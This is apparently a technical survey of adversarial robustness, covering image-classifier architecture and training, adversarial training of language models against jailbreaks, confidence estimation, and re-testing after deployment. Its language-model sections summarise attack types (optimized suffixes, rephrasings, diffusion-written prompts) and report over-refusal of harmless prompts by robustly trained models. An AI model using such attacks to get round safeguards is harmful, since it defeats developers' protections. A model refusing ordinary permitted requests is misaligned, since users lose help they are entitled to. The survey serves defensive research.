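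|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

These results do not show the effect of architecture alone, because the two best networks are also the largest. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule and a different optimizer, while the other three networks trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) with stronger augmentation. Each robust accuracy was measured on 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the difference between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

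The same study includes smaller versions of ConvNeXt and Swin, with about as many parameters as ViT-B. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, reached 56.8%, and Swin-B, a transformer, reached 57.3%. Both beat ViT-B, a plain transformer, by at least seven points. The study credits modern design features such as input patches, larger filters and fewer activation and normalization layers. These features could explain why ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B scored about the same, but not why ViT-B scored lower, since it also works on patches and has few activation and normalization layers.

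*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) gives a more controlled comparison of three small networks, all trained from scratch with the same simple recipe. ViT-S reached 31.8% robust accuracy. Isotropic ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions but keeps one resolution throughout, as ViT does, reached 31.7%, so replacing attention with convolutions made almost no difference. ConvNeXt-T, which has a staged design and starts from smaller patches, reached 37.1%, but it also has 28.6 million parameters, while the other two have about 22 million.

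### Recipes that suit one network and not another

Developers usually train modern image networks with heavy augmentation, such as Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment together. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found that this recipe works badly for adversarial training. With it, a transformer named XCiT-S12 reached 28.70% robust accuracy on ImageNet, well below the 35.51% of a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way for ResNets. Their own recipe made three changes:

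- Raising the attack budget gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.66 points.
- Using only crops, mirror images and small colour changes added 9.42 points.
- Increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, tenfold added 3.00 points.

XCiT-S12 then reached 41.78%, so the same transformer went from clearly worse than the ResNet to clearly better. Debenedetti and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more networks, including DeiT, a plain transformer, and PoolFormer, which replaces attention with averaging over neighbouring positions.

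| Network | Robust accuracy, heavy recipe | Robust accuracy, light recipe | Ordinary training, heavy recipe | Ordinary training, light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% | 80.53% | 78.96% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% | 37.90% | 74.61% | 73.38% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08% (training failed) | 44.44% | 79.87% | 77.70% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% | 34.72% | 76.84% | 75.74% |

The last two columns show that after ordinary training, clean accuracy was higher with the heavy recipe for all four networks. The largest gain, 2.2 points, was for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, although researchers often say that transformers need heavy augmentation because they lack the built-in preference for local patterns that convolutions provide.

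The difficulty of combining heavy augmentation with adversarial training seems to lie in the early stages of training. Singh and colleagues also saw ConvNeXt training fail when they used heavy augmentation with a random starting point. When they started from a network that had already learned to classify clean images, heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues had suggested that adversarial training already makes learning so hard that heavy augmentation uses up the network's capacity without a matching benefit. But if the network simply lacked capacity, a better starting point should not have helped this much.

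*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* also provides evidence against the light recipe. On a fixed Swin-S network, adding RandAugment and Mixup raised robust accuracy from 48.7% to 54.9%, and two smaller changes brought it to 55.6%. Larger weight decay lowered robust accuracy. The total gain of 6.9 points is almost as large as the difference between ViT-B and Swin-B, so a difference of this size is weak evidence that one architecture is more robust than another unless the training recipes suit both.

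### The stem and attacks in other norms

A network's first layers, called the stem, turn pixels into internal features. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and converts each in a single step. A convolutional stem applies several small overlapping filters in sequence, reducing the resolution gradually. Singh and colleagues trained networks with each stem on ℓ∞ attacks only, then also tested them on ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2 and ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75. Each cell gives robust accuracy first for the patch stem, then for the convolutional stem.

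| Network | ℓ∞ (used in training) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% → 49.5% | 38.0% → 48.4% | 14.9% → 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2% → 45.9% | 36.6% → 49.2% | 14.9% → 27.9% |
| ViT-S | 44.0% → 48.1% | 37.5% → 50.4% | 15.1% → 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.3% → 54.4% | 48.5% → 50.1% | 23.7% → 24.8% |
| ViT-B | 50.0% → 52.6% | 52.1% → 54.4% | 33.1% → 31.2% |

For the three small networks, the new stem added 10 to 13 points against the unforeseen norms and much less against the norm used in training. The stem hardly changes the number of parameters, so size does not explain the gain. Singh and colleagues also replaced the convolutional stem of another network, InternImage, with a patch stem. This reduced its robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but not to ℓ∞ attacks.

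The convolutional stem's benefit was much smaller in the large networks, which trained for 50 epochs instead of 300, and ViT-B lost some ℓ1 robustness. The benefit also depended on the training recipe. When ConvNeXt-T started from a pretrained network and used light augmentation, both stems gave 42.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Heavy augmentation lowered accuracy to 38.1% with the patch stem but raised it to 47.8% with the convolutional stem. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem has this effect.

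The best architecture can also depend on the attack. When both models had convolutional stems and were trained for longer, ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B by 1.5 points under ℓ∞ attacks but trailed it by about seven points under ℓ2 and nine under ℓ1.

### Activation functions, depth and normalization

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, x), whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. SiLU is a smooth alternative:

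SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x))

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that smooth activation functions improve the gradients used for both the training attack and the parameter updates. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with SiLU raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 33% to 42.3% with almost no change in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found gains of only about one point, and the ranking of the other activation functions changed when the training data included extra unlabelled images. It points out that the ImageNet result used weak training attacks of only a few steps. The two results may differ because better gradients matter less when the attack can take more steps.

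Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks and found that smooth activation functions helped only when batch normalization's learned scale and shift were exempt from weight decay. Batch normalization rescales each channel's activity using the statistics of the current batch, then applies this scale and shift. The block design they recommend keeps ReLU.

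The experiments also varied depth (the number of blocks) and width (the number of channels). With the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, and the best ratio of depth to width was about 7:3. Earlier studies had disagreed on this, but most had varied only one of the two or had not held computation constant.

Changing the blocks also helped. At about 270 million parameters, the improved block designed by Huang and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 56.8% to 60.5%, and raised clean accuracy by one percentage point. One component, squeeze-and-excitation, multiplies each channel by a learned factor. It usually helps ordinary training, but it made these networks less robust until they added a connection that bypasses it. Huang and colleagues suspect that squeeze-and-excitation suppressed or amplified some channels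 too strongly. The success of the bypass fits that explanation, but they did not test it directly.

The evidence on normalization is less settled. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, describes work that treats clean and attacked images as two separate domains. If they are, normalizing them with shared statistics could harm both, and researchers have proposed robust training without normalization layers. Huang and colleagues nevertheless kept batch normalization in their recommended block.

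### A comparison with separate tuning

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) addresses the recipe problem by tuning every configuration separately. The study adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small image datasets, using adversarial training or TRADES with ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. It then measured accuracy on clean images, under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and under common corruptions.

A convolutional network did best on all six collections. ConvNeXt-B with TRADES was the best overall configuration, with an average accuracy of about 66% over all the tests. Networks that combine convolution with attention came next. TRADES and standard adversarial training did about equally well on pure transformers, but TRADES was better on the convolutional and combined networks. A comparison that used only one of the two losses could therefore favour one type of architecture.

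These results are good evidence about networks with 5 to 90 million parameters trained on small datasets, but they don't show which architecture would perform best at a larger scale. The study gave each network the same amount of computation rather than the same number of trials, so networks that took more computation to train had fewer trials for finding good settings.

Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers found in 2021 that transformers trained the same way as convolutional networks were not inherently more robust, while a 2024 method made them more robust than convolutional networks. These studies, according to the paper, compare performance without analyzing what attention contributes during adversarial training. Claims that attention itself makes networks robust or fragile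 have little support.

### Architecture and common corruptions

The amount of training data can affect robustness to corruptions more than the architecture does. The table shows results from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, converted to mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. ImageNet-21k has 14 million images.

| Network | Ordinary training | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | Adversarial training |
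|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | – | 84.7 |
| ViT-B | 65.7 | 42.5 | 63.4 |
| Swin-B | 54.4 | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 46.8 | 40.4 | 61.2 |

With ordinary training, ViT-B is 19 points worse than ConvNeXt-B. Pretraining reduces the gap to about two points, so most of ViT-B's disadvantage comes from learning poorly from limited data.

Adversarial training made three of the networks perform worse on corrupted images, but ViT-B slightly better. The study suggests that attacked images act as extra data augmentation for ViT, which has few built-in assumptions about images. That is plausible, but most of the networks without adversarial training came from other developers, so other differences in training could also contribute.

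*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 networks on corruptions, geometric masks and other visible changes, and measured the share of correctly classified images that became misclassified. A tenfold increase in network size was associated with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in this share, compared with 3.2 for a tenfold increase in training data. The larger networks also tended to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so these figures do not separate the effects of size and data. The networks also differed in architecture and training method.

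### Structural requirements of uncertainty estimates

Temperature scaling works with any classifier that produces logits. Other uncertainty methods require particular layers, or a different kind of training.

Monte Carlo dropout needs dropout layers, which many ResNets lack. Developers can add them, but should then train the network with them, because a network trained without dropout has not learned to work with missing units. The uncertainty estimates also depend on where the dropout layers are. If the only one comes just before the output, the earlier layers compute the same features on every pass, so two images with identical features at that point will get the same uncertainty, however different they look.

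Ensembles work with any architecture, but training several networks adversarially takes a lot of computation. A TRADES step takes about nine times the computation of an ordinary training step, so training an ensemble of five networks this way takes about 45 times as much as training one ordinary network.

Distance-based methods need features that keep unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones. Spectral normalization helps by limiting how far each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. It divides the layer's weight matrix by its largest stretching factor, then multiplies by a chosen constant. In a residual block h(x) = x + g(x), suppose that g changes by at most c times the change in its input, with c below 1. Then

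(1 − c) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit on distance prevents the block from mapping two different inputs to the same point. It depends on the skip connection that adds the input x to the block's output, so a network without such connections gets only an upper limit. The lower limit also weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, each block can halve the distance between two inputs, so ten blocks could bring the features of two images about a thousand times closer than the images were. Batch normalization can undo the limit by scaling the activity up again. Even if the limit holds, developers still have to test the detector.

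Evidential networks need their own output layer and loss, because developers cannot simply convert the logits of an ordinary classifier into evidence. Ordinary training does not favor the logits (2, 1, 0) over (12, 11, 10), because both give the same softmax probabilities. If the evidence is exp(z), however, the first set gives an uncertainty u of about 0.21 and the second about 0.00001.

### Compression, resolution and fine-tuning

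Developers often compress a network before deploying it. Quantization stores its numbers at lower precision, for example as 8-bit integers, and pruning sets its least important parameters to zero. Both can reduce robustness without affecting clean accuracy. For example, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can shift the score of the linear classifier with equal weights by 1.74, so an image with a score of 1.80 is safe from that attack. If compression lowers the score to 1.70 and leaves the attack's effect unchanged, the clean prediction is still correct but the attack now succeeds. Compression could also move other scores the opposite way, so robustness has to be measured again after compression.

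That test should attack the compressed network, using a smooth approximation of the rounding steps to give the attack a usable gradient. Testers can also try attacks computed on the uncompressed network.

Pruning is also a concern because small networks can fail to learn from adversarial training at all. But robustness doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. Huang and colleagues' networks were more robust than standard wide ResNets with about twice as many parameters.

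Changing the image resolution can also affect robustness. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem on 224-by-224-pixel images and tested it at other sizes without retraining. With an attack budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 56.1% to 53.0% at 192 pixels, which saves computation, and rose to 57.3% at 256 pixels. With a budget of 8/255, raising the resolution to 320 pixels lowered robust accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9%, so the best resolution depends partly on the expected attack.

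Developers need to include attacks again when they fine-tune a trained network on new data, because nothing in the training loss preserves robustness if they use only clean images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* included attacks during fine-tuning and found that starting from an adversarially trained network worked best when developers updated only the last layer or trained for only five epochs. After 50 epochs of full training, the best network with this starting point ranked only ninth, and the best average accuracy over all the tests was about 66%, compared with about 41% after five epochs. A robust starting point is therefore most useful when the budget for fine-tuning is small.

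Starting adversarial training from pretrained weights can also reduce robustness. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* reports that a ViT-B initialised from CLIP's image encoder reached 42.8% robust accuracy, seven points less than one trained from scratch. The robustness gained from fine-tuning can also be narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on images covered with geometric masks, and the networks handled new mask shapes but not new colours.

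Robustness certificates also need checking whenever the deployment changes, because a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on hardware that rounds numbers or orders operations differently.

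## Adversarial training and confidence estimates in language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding, passes the embeddings through many layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. To write a response, it draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers alter the requests to get an answer anyway. Adversarial training makes these attacks succeed less often, but as with images, it helps mostly against attacks like those used in training.

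### Threat models for text

An attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount, but the smallest change to a prompt adds, removes or replaces a whole token. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in a question about a mushroom reverses its meaning, while translating the question into French changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning.

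An image classifier should give an altered photograph of a cat the same label as the original. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the usual goal for language models, which is to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) defines an attack more broadly, as any input that may lead to unintended output, even if an honest user typed it by accident.

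Let A(x) be the set of prompts that an attacker can make from a harmful request x, and let h(x, y) be 1 if the response y helps with that request. The worst-case risk is

max over x′ in A(x) of Pr[ h(x, y) = 1 ], with y drawn from the model's responses to x′

*MixAT* (2025) describes three choices of A(x):

- all rephrasings of x
- x followed by any k tokens
- all points within an ℓ2 distance ε of the embeddings of x

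The set of rephrasings has no precise boundary, because someone has to judge whether each one keeps the original intent. The set of added tokens is well defined, but a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences. The ℓ2 ball is as easy to define as an ℓ∞ ball for images, but most points in it do not correspond to any text.

Measuring h is also difficult. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge the responses, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites tests in which such judges were often only slightly better than random guessing. Responses also vary between attempts. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 100 attempts, so a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), a position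 paper, argues that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than robustness to small changes in images, which is largely unsolved.

### Training on prompts, embeddings and activations

Adversarial training for text keeps the min-max objective used for images. The attack in the inner step can change the prompt, its embeddings or the model's hidden activations. For models that write text, the loss typically has three terms, each averaged over training examples:

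log P(harmful response | x′) − log P(refusal | x′) − log P(normal response | ordinary prompt)

Minimizing this loss makes the harmful response less likely and the refusal more likely, and the last term preserves behaviour on ordinary prompts. The first term has no lower limit, so training could keep lowering the probability of a response that is already very unlikely. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore leaves out tokens whose log-probability is below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%).

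Adversarial training on prompts changes the tokens themselves. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in rounds with text classifiers in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. In each round, they made 200 new adversarial examples by attacking the current model, added them to a pool, then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. This method uses real attacks, but finding them requires trying many candidates because an attacker cannot take a small gradient step from one token to another. According to *MixAT*, a 2024 method called R2D2 needed more than 100 GPU-hours to train a model with 7 billion parameters on optimized suffixes (tokens added to the end of the prompt).

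Continuous adversarial training (CAT), also from 2024, changes the embeddings instead. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works as it does on pixels, and Hu and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude more efficient than training on prompts. The altered embeddings rarely match real tokens, so it is less obvious why the method should help. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove for a simplified linear model that training with a larger radius in embedding space lowers the bound on the error under attack. This supports the method, but real language models are not linear.

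Later methods choose the training examples more carefully. *MixAT* rephrases some prompts and then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased prompts, which moves the ℓ2 ball closer to attacks that people might write. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden activations, the numbers passed between layers. *Trusted Model Environment* perturbs four layers within an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, using eight PGD steps, and adds a KL term to the loss to keep the model close to the original. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) uses a more specific perturbation that removes activity associated with refusing while training the model to refuse anyway. Like CAT,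 LAT avoids the search over tokens but still needs several gradient computations for each update. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by training a small set of added parameters and using a surrogate model in the attack step.

### Transfer to other attacks

*MixAT* compared these methods on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded. The last column shows how many prompts the model answered from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

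| Training | Rephrasing | Optimized suffix | At least one of the attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Rephrasings | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rephrasings and embeddings (MixAT) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Training on either suffixes or rephrasings gave limited protection against the other. The attack figures come in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that only 40 requests were tested, but these gaps are far too large to be chance. One version of LAT failed against at least one attack on 97.5% of requests. The other lowered that share to 52.5%, but its score on general knowledge questions fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, about what guessing would give.

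MixAT was much less effective against a newer attack. Hu and colleagues tested a variant of MixAT on Llama-3-8B. Each of four familiar attacks succeeded on at most 4% of requests, but prompts written by a diffusion language model succeeded on 77%. The same prompts succeeded on 88% of requests against CAT and 94% against LAT.

Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains on prompts from such a diffusion model and perturbs their embeddings. It lowered the success rate of the new attack to 32%, and at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests. The test used new requests but the same type of attack as in training, so this is evidence that training covered a known gap. Without the embedding perturbations, the diffusion prompts succeeded even less often, on 23% of requests, but repeated random variations of a prompt still succeeded on 88%.

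### Recovery and over-refusal

A model can also learn to begin its responses with a refusal without learning to stop once it has started to comply. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, address this by letting the model respond to an attacked prompt x′ while a frozen copy of it receives the original request x. At each position t, training reduces

KL( p(next token | x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p₀(next token | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

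where p is the model, p₀ is the copy and y₁…yₜ₋₁ is the response so far. Like the second term of TRADES, this brings predictions on clean and attacked inputs together. Here it does so throughout a response, including after a harmful beginning, so the model can learn to change course if the copy would. A similar term on ordinary prompts limits unwanted changes.

| Model and training | At least one attack succeeds | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harmless prompts answered |
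|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| DAT | 44% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| Self-distillation | 14% | 78.2% | 31.2% |
| DAT, then self-distillation | 1% | 75.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| DAT | 47% | 63.1% | 42.4% |
| Self-distillation | 8% | 63.3% | 44.0% |

The most robust model refused nearly two thirds of the harmless prompts in XSTest. These prompts are deliberately confusing, so everyday refusal rates should be lower, but the over-refusal is still serious and hardly shows in the MMLU scores. On Qwen, self-distillation raised the refusal rate from 8% to 68% for harmless prompts containing words with a second, violent meaning, such as "kill". The loss term for ordinary prompts is essential. In a short training run on Llama, the model answered 75.6% of the XSTest prompts when the loss included this term and none when it did not. Because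 a model that refuses everything resists every attack, a low attack success rate is uninformative without a measure of over-refusal.

The self-distilled model was trained on every attack type in this test, though with different requests, so these results do not show how it would do against an unforeseen attack. The comparison also depends on how researchers run the attacks. Hu and colleagues reported that 18% of requests succeeded against DAT on the same Qwen model, compared with 44% here. Most of the difference comes from one attack that uses a second language model to rewrite prompts, which succeeded on none of the requests in their study and 35% in this one. Published robustness figures for language models are therefore upper bounds that a better attack can lower, as they are for image classifiers.

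### Model size and computation

Howe and colleagues tested models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters on classification tasks, such as recognizing spam, where a correct label exists and attack success is easy to measure. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the model easier to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, also found that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack.

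Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Their robustness also transferred better when the attacker's text moved from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through. When the text moved to the beginning, no model's robustness transferred reliably.

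Howe and colleagues found that, for a given model size, doubling the computation spent on adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage with sufficiently large models, but this extrapolates from classifiers trained on one kind of attack. Embedding or latent methods, which the study did not test, need less computation and could change the balance.

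### Token probability, stated confidence and semantic entropy

The simplest confidence estimate for a language model combines the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. This estimate depends on wording as well as content, because the probability of one answer is split between phrasings such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Another approach is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or to ask whether its answer is true and read the probability of the token "True", a method called P(True).

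Semantic entropy compares several answers to the same question:

1. Sample, for example, five answers.
2. Group answers that mean the same. A separate model checks whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model answered a multiple-choice question with D, with zero token entropy, when the correct answer was B. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits, so only semantic entropy indicated that the answer might be wrong. Five samples from a distribution with zero entropy would all agree, so the sampling must have used different settings from the original answer, such as a higher temperature. Semantic entropy therefore depends on how the developer draws the samples.

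### Consistent errors

Semantic entropy fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's wrong main answer a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all agree with it. They measured how well several scores separate errors from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

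| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained on hidden activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second language model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, since answers that all agree have zero entropy whether they are right or wrong. The drop in the other scores is more informative because the definition does not require it. Inconsistent errors became rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors did not.

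*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the fully consistent answers were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

Ensembles of image classifiers have a similar weakness, since their members can make the same mistake. Semantic entropy is more vulnerable because all the samples come from one model. A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B's errors were self-consistent.

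Reasoning before answering makes the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the parameters unchanged. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched rose from 38% to 51% on a set of mathematics problems, and it rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they were mostly wrong on fewer problems. But in one 8-billion-parameter comparison, correct answers tended to have higher token probabilities when reasoning was off, while errors did when it was on, so a confidence threshold set in one mode could do harm in the other.

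### What remains untested

Robustness certificates do not transfer easily from images to language. A proof for an ℓ2 ball around a prompt's embeddings would not cover a rephrasing outside the ball, and nobody can write down the full set of rephrasings that a broader proof would have to cover.

It is also unclear how well confidence estimates for text withstand deliberate manipulation. Attackers can raise or lower an image classifier's entropy, but Tan et al. and Althoubi used ordinary questions, so their results do not show whether an attacker could make a language model repeat a false answer more consistently.

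Adversarial training may make agreement between samples less useful as a measure of confidence. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' tests, the DAT-trained Qwen model gave the same refusal sentence in 99.66% of 100,000 responses to harmful requests. It also gave that sentence in response to 112 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. If it repeats the sentence as consistently when sampled again on those 112 prompts, semantic entropy will be close to zero for both justified and unjustified refusals.

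## Which evidence survives when a new concern appears after deployment

A test result remains true of the network, images and attack that produced it. But when someone discovers a new way for a deployed system to fail, earlier results may cover only part of what users now need to know. How much they cover depends on which part of the robustness claim the new concern affects: the allowed changes S, the input distribution D, the set of classes, the tolerated error δ, or the property itself.

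### How each kind of concern affects earlier results

The table shows what earlier results still establish, provided that the network itself stays the same.

| New concern | Augmentation results still show | Adversarial training results still show | Uncertainty results still show | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new attack (S) | Accuracy under the tested corruptions | Robust accuracy under the old attacks | Calibration and detection on unattacked inputs | Accuracy and confidence under the new attack, alone and combined with old ones |
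| New weather, sensor or site (D) | Accuracy under the old conditions | Robust accuracy on images from the old conditions | Calibration and coverage under the old conditions | All of these, on labelled images from the new conditions |
| A new class | Accuracy on the old classes | Robust accuracy on the old classes | Detection rates for the unknown classes already tested | How often the system rejects the new class, with and without an attack |
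| A lower tolerated error (δ) | The same error rates, perhaps from too few images | An upper bound on true robust accuracy | The error at any confidence threshold, recomputed from stored predictions | The error rate, on more images or with certificates |
| A new property, such as fairness or privacy | Accuracy for each group, if the images have group labels | Robust accuracy for each group, if the images have group labels | Coverage for each group, if the images have group labels | Groups with few test images; privacy, with attacks designed to extract information |

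If an attacker can choose between old and new attacks, a network's accuracy against that attacker cannot exceed its accuracy under the new attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested a network trained against ℓ2 attacks. If its developer learned about StAdv after deployment, they could still claim 70% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, but less than 1% against an attacker free to use either.

A developer can use old test results to calculate the effect of some changes in the input distribution, without collecting new images. Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of images in clear weather and 10% in fog. If the share of foggy images rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 2.8% to 6%. This calculation fails if the new fog is denser than the fog in the test images. A new sensor changes every image, so there may be no old error rate to reuse.

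If a new class appears and the system only needs to reject it, the developer can keep the network and test its detector on that class. If the system has to recognize the class, the network needs another output and more training, so the old results describe a network that is no longer in use.

A stricter error limit often requires more test images. If a network makes no errors on n independent images, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An error-free test on 3,000 images therefore supports a limit of 0.1%, while a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000 images. Under attack, only certificates can show that a network meets the new limit, however many images are tested.

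To check fairness, developers can sort stored predictions by group, but they need to know each person's group. Cresswell points out that this means collecting sensitive information such as age or race, which creates a privacy risk.

### Waymo's recall over gates and chains

Real failures can be hard to sort this way. In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, after 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations. Some of the cars had hit gates and chains.

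Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), its formal defect notice to the regulator, NHTSA, gives the later history. NHTSA asked about seven collisions with gates or chains that happened between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then reported nine more, which happened between February and December 2024. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

Waymo says its engineers already knew about the problem and were working on it when the investigation began. The company released the main software update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it on every affected car by 26 December. It filed the recall on 12 May 2025 for 1,212 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. NHTSA closed the investigation that July, according to *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

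Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, and gives no further cause. If the software failed to detect a chain, the perception tests need more chains and gates, seen in different light and from different distances, while earlier measurements of the brakes still apply. If it detected the chain and drove on, the perception results may still be sound, and the part that plans the car's movements needs testing. A collision with a chain does not refute earlier results on pedestrians in either case.

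Waymo does not describe how it trained the software in its filing, so the recall is not evidence for or against data augmentation, adversarial training or uncertainty estimation. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no rate, and nobody can calculate one from the 16 collisions without knowing the distance driven. The last collision, on 11 December 2024, happened after Waymo released the update but before the whole fleet had it, so the date alone doesn't show whether that car was running the new software.

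### Defences that make a new concern worse

A defence can increase a risk that becomes a concern only after deployment. For instance, a hospital might adversarially train a network on patients' scans and later have to show that the network does not reveal whose scans it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular example was in the training data. Cresswell cites an experiment by Song and colleagues in which six common adversarial defences all made these attacks more successful than they were against the same model without a defence.

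Cresswell explains that adversarial training can increase the influence of individual training examples on the model. Robust overfitting, in which a network resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones, probably contributes. If a network withstands an attack on 90% of its training images but only 50% of new images, someone can guess "training image" when it withstands the attack and "new image" when it doesn't, and be right 70% of the time on an equal mix. For an ordinary network that correctly classifies every training image and 95% of new ones, guessing "training image" whenever the classification is correct is right only 52.5% of the time. Remedies for robust overfitting, such as early stopping, may also reduce this privacy risk, but developers would have to test that.

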